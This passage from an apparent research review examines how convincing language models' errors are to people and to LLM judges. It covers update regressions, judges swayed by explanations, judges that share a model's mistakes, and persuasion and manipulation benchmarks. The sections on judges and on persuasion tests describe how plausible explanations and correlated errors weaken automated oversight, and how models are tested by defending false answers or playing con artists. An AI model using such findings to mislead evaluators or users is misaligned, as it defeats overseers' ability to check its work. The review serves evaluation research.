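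People's generalizations were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81. A simple baseline using only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples but no special training, reached 0.64. BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures. On average, it predicted a 46% probability that someone would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

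Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to simulate people's expectations of eight real models. Let y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the probability of success that people assign. The score is

Σ [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / Σ [y + α(1 − y)]

The weight α is the cost of a mistake relative to the benefit of a correct answer. A person with this cost should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and α = 99 to one of 99%. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule links its penalty and threshold in the same way. These are the scores for four of the models:

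| Threshold for using the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of the eight models when mistakes matter little and the worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for tasks the models can't do.

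The formula suggests a narrower conclusion, because at α = 99 errors carry almost all the weight in both the numerator and the denominator. The number of errors nearly cancels out, leaving a score close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it, on average, slightly more than a 60% chance of success on the questions it failed, and the same is true of Alpaca. GPT-4's errors were a little less expected, but it may still have made far fewer of them. Suppose one model fails 20 questions out of 100 and another fails 60. If people expect success on 63% of the first model's failures and 61% of the second's, they wrongly expect success 12.6 times for the first model and 36.6 times for the second.

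The differences are also small, with only 1.3 points between the best and worst models at the 99% threshold. Each score is based on 500 pairs of questions. The researchers drew these pairs at random, and seeing one answer seldom changes people's expectations about an unrelated question, so the scores mostly reflect what people expect of language models in general. The proof that a better model can do worse when people use it still holds, but the experiment is weak evidence that this happened with GPT-4. It also can't show how current models compare, and people's expectations may have changed since 2024 as they gained experience with chatbots.

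### Updates that move the errors

A user's knowledge of where a model fails can become outdated when the developer updates the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She may now make mistakes that she would not have made with the less accurate version.

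They define an update's compatibility score as

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors. To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not with the help of an AI named Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a method that was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even. Workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

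After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, in which the errors stayed in the same region or shrank to part of it, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects where Marvin had been right. The compatible update improved workers' results. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where it made errors.

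Under these payoffs, the loss could be large. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts 80 recommendations in every 100, all correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose all 15 of the new Marvin's errors are on objects for which she has learned to trust its recommendations. If she continues as before, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns $0.20.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%. They then added a penalty to the training objective for errors on cases that the old classifier had got right. Up to a point, this raised compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a substantial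 loss.

Updates to language models also introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined successive versions of small open models released between 2023 and 2025 and measured the share of previously correct answers that became wrong (1 − C). On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and the updated versions failed 10 to 17 of these. After each update, the model therefore failed at least 8% of the problems it had previously solved, even though average accuracy across the tasks rose by at least 4 points.

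Qwen3 got some easy questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which matched the answer key, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Another question was about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen3's wrong total is consistent with 13 classes a week (5 + 8) instead of 33 (5 × 5 + 8).

Sheng and Lu also tested whether the old model's confidence could predict which correct answers the update would make wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, it predicted them fairly well for the five updates between comparable models (AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84), so the new errors were mostly on questions where the old model had been unsure. On HumanEval, a coding test, it was little better than chance (0.44 to 0.64), so a programmer could not have relied on checking only the kinds of problem where the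 old model had been unsure.

Larger models show regressions too. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on many separate output requirements. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases, and large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text unless the prompt asked for it. Users who relied on this behavior without asking for it would have had no instruction to point to when it changed.

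The size of a model update seems to affect how many correct judgements are lost. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Major new versions could cause severe losses on cases that the old version had judged correctly, while minor updates could be more stable. With one prompt, updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the earlier correct judgements.

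These newer studies counted broken answers but did not test how users reacted to them. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game saw the result of every decision, so they could notice that Marvin had changed and adapt. People who use a chatbot rarely get feedback that quickly. Without it, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not learn to distrust even an assistant that was always wrong. An update could therefore mislead chatbot users for longer than it misled the workers in the game.

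## Can a language model stand in for human evaluators?

A language model can help find errors, but researchers have not yet shown that one can predict which errors people will accept. The closest tests found either a weak match with people's judgements or only as much agreement as would be expected if the model and the people made unrelated mistakes.

LLM judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than paid human readers. An LLM judge takes seconds to reach a verdict that takes a reader several minutes, and evaluators can rerun it whenever a developer releases a new model.

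### Detecting errors and predicting acceptance

A judge that predicts human acceptance should accept the wrong answers that people would accept and reject the ones they would catch. A judge that is good at detecting errors does this badly because it also rejects the wrong answers that people would accept. Suppose readers accept 12 of model A's 20 wrong answers and 4 of model B's 20. A perfect detector accepts none from either model, so it gives both a false positive rate of 0% and misses the difference the evaluator wanted to measure.

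A weaker judge isn't necessarily better, because it has to accept the same errors that people accept, not just the same number. Suppose a judge accepts 12 of model A's 20 errors, as people do, but its choices are unrelated to theirs. On average, it would agree with them on only 10.4 of the 20 answers. Its overall acceptance rate for model A matches people's exactly, but only by chance, so there is no reason to expect a match for model B.

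In principle, a model that is good at detecting errors could still predict which ones readers would accept if evaluators prompted it to do so, just as an experienced teacher knows which mistakes pupils tend to overlook. But researchers usually prompt the model for its own verdict.

### Explanations make most judges accept more

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can process images as well as text. Each test item had an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. One asked which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of the period. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had generated 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The judges rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", without seeing the answer key. The researchers kept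 the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation:

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| Correct answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including compliments and threats, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification. All three kinds of explanation made the judges more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, the criterion c fell by about 0.4, while discriminability, d′, did not clearly change. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

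The judges responded to the content of the explanations. Empty phrases about "carefully examining the image" made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Knowing the answer helped, but persuasive arguments still raised the judges' acceptance of wrong answers from 16% to 23% on 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time.

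This resembles the way longer explanations raised people's confidence in both right and wrong answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. When wrong answers came with a plain justification, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 32% of them and InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, accepted 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro even accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without. The most effective persuasion techniques also differed between judges.

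Evaluators who used one of these judges in place of human readers could therefore find errors to be almost any degree of convincing, depending on which one they chose. The study can't show which judge is closest to people, because its four human annotators only checked the quality of the items, such as whether the explanations were readable and coherent, and did not decide whether to accept the answers.

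### Telling judges to be careful

Cai and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the judges' instructions. One version told them to be conservative about accepting an answer, and another told them to work out their own answer first. These are the averages for ten judges that saw persuasive arguments, with their results without any explanation for comparison:

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
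|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.8% | 77.5% |
| Explanation | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| Explanation, told to be conservative | 69.6% | 85.7% |
| Explanation, told to solve first | 72.5% | 86.7% |

The explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 16 points. Telling judges to be conservative removed 6 of those points, and telling them to solve the question first removed 3. The signal detection formulas give a d′ between 0.51 and 0.55 for every row, so the instructions made the judges more cautious but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

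The test of solving first was weak because the judges had little opportunity to work anything out. They had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers had set their reasoning to the lowest level available.

The effects also varied between judges. Telling Gemma 3-12B to be conservative cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 74% to 52%, while InternVL3.5-8B's acceptance rose by one point under the same instruction. Because one sentence can change a judge's acceptance rate by more than 20 points, evaluators need data from people to know which instructions to use.

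### Weighting verdicts by confidence

*Persuasion override rate* is the name that *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* gives to the share of questions on which a judge chooses a false answer over a true one. One copy of a model explains the true answer neutrally, another argues forcefully for a false one, and a third decides which is correct. The confidence-weighted version gives more weight to decisions the judge is sure of:

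CW-POR = Σ oᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if the judge chooses the false answer on question i and 0 if it chooses the true one, and cᵢ is its confidence. To calculate the confidence, the researchers divide the judge's own rating, from 1 to 5, by 5. They then multiply the result by the higher of the two probabilities that the judge assigns to the answers. For example:

| Question | Judge's choice | Rating | Probability | Confidence |
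|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False answer | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | True answer | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | True answer | 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | True answer | 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The judge chose the false answer once in four questions, so the unweighted rate is 25%. The weighted rate is 0.90/2.00, or 45%, because the judge was most confident when it was wrong. The weighted rate also rises if the judge becomes less confident in its correct choices. Halving its confidence on questions 2 to 4 would raise the rate to 62% without making the false answer any more convincing.

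The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Most of the judges had their lowest weighted rate when the answers were limited to 90–120 words. The true answers always had a neutral style and the false ones an emotional style, so the results can't separate the effect of style from that of content. Each judge also saw the true answer beside the false one, which a chatbot user normally doesn't. No people took part, but evaluators could apply the formula to human readers who rate their own confidence.

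### People and models rating the same explanations

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) did include people in an earlier study, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They used "adversarial helpfulness" to mean that an explanation makes a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 commonsense questions, they chose a wrong answer that they considered only slightly worse than the correct one, then instructed GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT to argue for it.

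Crowdworkers rated how convincing each wrong answer was before and after they saw the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5. Three open models rated them on the same scale. These are the averages for GPT-4's explanations:

| Rated by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| WizardLM-70B | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Vicuna-33B | 1.64 | 3.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.61 | 2.59 |

On average, the explanations made the wrong answers more convincing to people and to two of the three models. But for individual explanations, none of the models' ratings correlated significantly with people's. An evaluator who saw only the averages might have missed this and chosen WizardLM as a substitute for people.

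This doesn't prove that the models judged the explanations differently from people in general, because the crowdworkers also agreed poorly with one another. Each explanation had only three human ratings, and when those are inconsistent, their average is hard for any judge to predict. The model ratings have problems too. Ajwani and colleagues report identical averages for all three explainers, although each generated its own explanations. In one set of language questions, Mixtral gave every answer the same rating after the explanation.

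People's ratings rose much less for Claude's explanations (3.66 to 3.72) and ChatGPT's (3.74 to 3.84). However, these crowdworkers had already found the wrong answers more convincing before seeing an explanation, so the groups may have used the scale differently.

### Judges that make the same mistakes as the model

A judge can accept a wrong answer without being persuaded, because it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose a model and a judge are each 80% accurate on 100 questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge would on average fail on 4 of the 20 questions the model gets wrong. If they have similar weaknesses, it might fail on 15 and miss many more of the model's errors.

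Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this overlap. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In this formula, c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, c_exp is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). If the two models in the example are both wrong on 15 questions, they are both right on 75, so c_obs is 0.90. With a c_exp of 0.68, k is 0.69. The correction is necessary because accurate models often agree by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

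Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), avoids this by comparing the probabilities the models assign to each option.

They then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without the answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

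This bias would distort a ranking of models by how persuasive their errors are, because a judge would accept more errors from models similar to itself even if their arguments were no better. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough, since the bias extended beyond a judge's own model family. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes tend to be more alike when the models are more capable. Evaluators could reduce the problem by asking the judge for its own answer first and counting only the cases where that answer differs from the model's, as Berger and colleagues did with people.

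The errors of an evaluator and the model it evaluates overlap most when a model checks its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models generate something with a specified property, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to reproduce more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed in a separate dataset. A model's approval of its own answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

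### Solutions with known flaws

To measure how well a judge detects errors, evaluators need wrong solutions whose flaws are known. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five such datasets with help from experts:

| Dataset | Content | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | Drafts by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts to fool non-experts |
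| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly maths and science | Errors inserted by GPT-4 and checked by hand |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reviewed sentence by sentence |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Bugs inserted by GPT-4 that it later failed to detect |

Researchers can use the experts' notes to check whether a judge that rejects a solution has found the real error. A judge that rejects a sound step and overlooks the faulty one reaches the right verdict by luck. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models tested at classifying solutions as correct or flawed, but much worse at identifying the first error.

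The medical questions were hard for doctors, who spent a median of 29 minutes on each. Individual clinicians classified 57.7% of GPT-4's solutions correctly and identified the flaw in 34.4% of the wrong ones. Almost all the models did better than individual clinicians on both tasks. The models are therefore useful for finding errors but are poor substitutes for clinicians, because they would reject wrong answers that a clinician would accept.

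A single clinician also accepted about 56% of GPT-4's wrong medical solutions, but the datasets include no verdicts from lay readers. The experts tried to make the science errors convincing to non-experts, but Recchia and colleagues did not test whether non-experts were convinced. If researchers showed those solutions to non-experts under a time limit, they could compare the errors that people accept with the errors that a judge misses.

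### Testing a judge on new models

To show that a language model judge can replace human readers, researchers would need people's verdicts on wrong answers from several models. They would use the verdicts for some of these models to choose the judge, its instructions and its threshold for acceptance. The judge would then have to predict whether people accept each wrong answer from the remaining models. The test would use separate models because evaluators want to use the judge on models that nobody has yet tested with people.

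The predicted acceptance rates also have to be accurate, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. If people accept 30%, 40% and 50% of three models' errors and a judge accepts 5%, 40% and 75%, the correlation is perfect, but two of the judge's rates are off by 25 percentage points. An LLM judge in *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, similarly exaggerated the gap between the best and worst models, which partly explains why its scores correlated with people's scores more strongly than people's scores did with each other.

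No published study appears to have run the whole test. The closest is *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared three small commercial models with 19 students on 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them correct. Each student judged eight answers with the model's justification and eight without it. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

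If judges are right on a share a of the answers and students on a share b, and their mistakes are unrelated, kappa should be about (2a − 1)(2b − 1). This assumes that each group is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. The last column gives the result:

| What the judges did | Judges' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Kappa | Kappa if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the answer only | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
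| Saw the answer only, reasoned first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Saw the justification | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Saw the justification, reasoned first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Nearly all of the agreement between the judges and people could come from both groups usually being right, although Zhu and colleagues interpret the higher values as evidence that judges approximate people when their abilities match. Only the agreement in the third row is noticeably higher than unrelated mistakes would produce, and it is based on about 150 student judgements. Agreement in the first row is low partly because the researchers chose equal numbers of answers that direct judgement got right and wrong. To learn whether the judges made the same mistakes as the students, researchers would have to compare the two groups' verdicts on the wrong answers alone.

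The researchers also chose the judges' settings using these same students' verdicts, so the study does not test the judges on new data. The researchers then applied the judges to factual questions as well as maths, and concluded that more accurate models' justifications don't make errors easier to spot. In one comparison, training the open model Tulu 3.1 on preferences made its wrong answers to school maths problems harder to detect. Of the errors the judges missed when they saw only the answer, the share they caught after reading the justification fell from 72% to 60%. The same may be true for human readers, but the study measured this only with LLM judges.

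*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how susceptible language models are to misinformation, compared a judge with people more directly. People rated how trustworthy 180 generated claims were, without knowing the judge's verdicts. Claims the judge accepted averaged 3.24, compared with 2.95 for those it rejected. Given one accepted and one rejected claim, people trusted the accepted one more about 59% of the time (an AUC of 0.59). In a separate test, two annotators compared pairs of claims. Among pairs where the judge had accepted only one claim, the annotators agreed on a winner in 46. They preferred the accepted claim in 29 of these (63%), which could easily be due to chance.

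## What would show that the score measures something real?

Any experiment that shows wrong answers to readers will produce a human false positive rate. To show that this number measures how convincing a model's errors are, researchers would have to get similar results with other readers, questions and measurement methods. The score would also have to differ from accuracy, predict what people do outside the experiment, and change when the errors are made easier to spot. Experiments so far have covered only some of these requirements. In the closest large comparison, which covered nine tests of persuasion, the models rated most persuasive mostly differed from test to test.

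Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl and divides it into two parts. Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same property. For example, a model that does better than average on one maths benchmark should also do so on another. Discriminant validity means that the score agrees less with measures of different properties.

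### Other readers, other questions

A score that changes with every new set of questions can't agree with anything else, so repeatability limits all the other tests. One way to measure it is to divide the questions at random into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half has fewer questions than the full test, so researchers correct the correlation h with the Spearman-Brown formula:

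reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full test has an estimated reliability of 0.75. Researchers can divide the readers in the same way.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, chose their sample sizes with a related formula:

reliability = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²/n)

Here s_b² is the variance between models, s_w² is the variance between results for the same model, and n is the number of items. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong answers a test of error persuasiveness needs. When readers accept about half of the wrong answers, the variance of a single verdict is 0.25. If models' true false positive rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a reliability of 0.9 requires 100 wrong answers per model, each judged once by a different reader. If the standard deviation is 8 points,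 it requires about 350 wrong answers per model. A model with 95% accuracy would have to answer about 7,000 questions to produce 350 errors.

The 0.63 correlation between evaluators' verdicts in Wen and colleagues' programming task is encouraging, but it covers right and wrong answers together. It also measures agreement on individual programs. Two groups of readers could disagree about many single answers and still rank the models in the same order, or agree about many answers and rank the models differently.

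### Nine tests of persuasion on fifteen models

No gold standard for persuasiveness exists, so Dementaviciute and colleagues tested whether published tests agree with each other, rather than which one is right. Tests that reliably disagree can't all be measuring the same thing. They adapted nine automated tests to a shared setup and ran them on fifteen models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini simulated the person to be persuaded wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

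They then compared how the tests ranked the models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows each test's correlation with the average ranking from the other eight, and with a capability score based on two standard benchmarks:

| Test | The model's task | Other tests | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.85 | 0.65 |
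| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about society or politics | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a person's text more persuasive | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a secret codeword without noticing | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | 0.40 | 0.50 |
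| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | 0.39 | not calculated |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests had a reliability above 0.8, and the correlation between pairs of these eight averaged 0.25, with a maximum of 0.73. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most tests, which accounts for much of the agreement. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00.

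Noise could produce low correlations even if two tests measured the same thing. To allow for this, Dementaviciute and colleagues used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = ρ / √(r_a × r_b)

Here ρ is the observed correlation and r_a and r_b are the reliabilities of the two tests. If both reliabilities were 0.5, the correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.5. But these tests were much more reliable, so it raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. That is still far below the 0.7 that researchers often expect from two measures of one property.

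Mislead Debate was the unreliable test, with a reliability of 0.74. Much of the problem seems to have come from a limit of 512 tokens per message. When the researchers removed the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.21. The token limit, which has nothing to do with persuasion, had largely determined the order of the models.

Only the False Claim and Mislead Debate tests concern false answers. In both, the researchers choose the wrong answer and instruct the model to defend it, so neither test covers mistakes the model makes on its own. False Claim is the more reliable of the two, and its results differ most from those of the other tests. General persuasiveness scores are therefore a poor substitute for a test of how persuasive a model's errors are.

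The comparison is limited evidence about people, because GPT-4.1 mini may accept different arguments than a human reader would, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human ones on only one test, Rationale, where the two agreed 77% of the time. Using the same simulated reader throughout should have made the tests agree more, which makes their low agreement more striking. When the researchers repeated two of the tests with a Claude model as the reader, the rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83. With fifteen models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, so the average correlation is more informative than those of individual pairs.

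### Ability and willingness

Some of the disagreement came from refusals, which Dementaviciute and colleagues scored as zero, the same as a failed attempt to persuade. When they left out refusals and empty responses, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of this increase came from Claude Fable 5.1 refusing every game of MakeMeSay. Most of the rest came from Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which refused nearly every round of MakeMePay.

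Models can also decline a task without openly refusing. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false answer instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If a paragraph that declines the task never persuades anyone, the score is a product:

score = share of attempts where the model complies × success rate when it complies

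By this formula, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that complied 88% of the time and had the median success rate would score 55%, only because it complied more often. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false answer, the models that declined most often appeared to be the most persuasive, and False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

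A low score can mean that a model is unable to mislead people, or that it is able to but doesn't. Users benefit either way, but if someone removes or bypasses the model's safety training, how misleading it is will depend mostly on its ability.

A model assigned a wrong answer to defend may concede the point, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that conceded rarely persuaded anyone. A model that often concedes would therefore get a low score on such a test even if the mistakes it makes unprompted are very convincing. Testing a model's own mistakes avoids most of this problem because nobody has asked the model to defend anything false. Researchers who assign wrong answers should report how often the model conceded or refused, and the success rate when it did neither.

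### Same property or same format?

Scores on the five tests that mainly involve honest argument correlated fairly well with one another, averaging 0.56. The average was 0.03 for the three tests that involve manipulation (MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and False Claim). This split is only suggestive, because Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests and none was significant after they corrected for the number of attempts.

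An earlier study of manipulation supports the same conclusion. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through six simulated environments, including a negotiation, a debate and a sales conversation. In each environment, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when the instructions permitted it. Across the first five environments, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least as a seller.

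Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That may be too strong, because the environments measured different things. The debate score measured success by counting how often simulated jurors moved towards the false side. The sales score counted how many of the seller's answers were misleading or false, whether or not the buyer believed them. A model that lied often but unconvincingly would score high on sales and low on the debate. With only six models, each correlation also has a standard error of about 0.45.

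Two tests can agree only because they share a format, so agreement doesn't prove that they measure the same property. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, tests of reasoning correlated with tests of knowledge about as strongly as with one another.

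Desai and colleagues analyzed benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks that used an LLM judge formed their own group.

A high or low score on a bias benchmark such as BBQ can reflect something other than bias. In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. By contrast, scores on OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with other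 tests of excessive refusal than with any capability.

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations between benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may have several independent parts. The persuasiveness of errors could have independent parts too. A model's wrong programs might be convincing because they pass simple tests, and its wrong medical advice because it sounds caring. Valid scores for programming and medicine would then disagree, and evaluators would have to report them separately.

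A design from 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, can separate the property from the format. Researchers measure at least two properties, each with at least two methods. Suppose they measure how often people accept a model's wrong answers and how often they accept its correct ones, both in written answers with a three-minute limit and in five-minute conversations. They do this for many models and get these invented correlations:

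| Pair of measures | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, written and conversation | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong and correct answers, both written | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers written, correct answers in conversation | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the score measures something real, measures of the same property should agree best, even when they use different methods. A bad result would show that the written test mostly measures how readily people accept anything a model writes in that format, which is called response bias in signal detection theory.

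### Separation from general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a simple check of whether a safety benchmark measures more than general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and put them on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on this combination, which accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores counted as better.

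About half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied correlated strongly with capability. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81, higher than the average of 0.68 between capability benchmarks. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model and then advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −0.67, so the more capable models agreed with their users more.

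Their results on calibration are the most useful for error persuasiveness. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score is a sum:

Brier score = calibration error² + average of p(1 − p)

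A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident has a Brier score of about 0.05, while a model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a score of 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated, so comparing them by Brier score mostly compares their accuracy.

The accepted-error rate has the same weakness because 1 − accuracy is one of its factors. If readers accept half of every model's errors, models with 70%, 85% and 95% accuracy have accepted-error rates of 15%, 7.5% and 2.5%. These differences come entirely from accuracy, since the errors are equally convincing. The accepted-error rate is still the better estimate of harm, but researchers who want to test whether error persuasiveness is separate from accuracy should use the human false positive rate, with matched errors to control for question difficulty.

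The nine persuasion tests show how much of the agreement between two measures can come from capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking that capability predicts:

ρ_ab·C = (ρ_ab − ρ_aC × ρ_bC) / √[(1 − ρ_aC²)(1 − ρ_bC²)]

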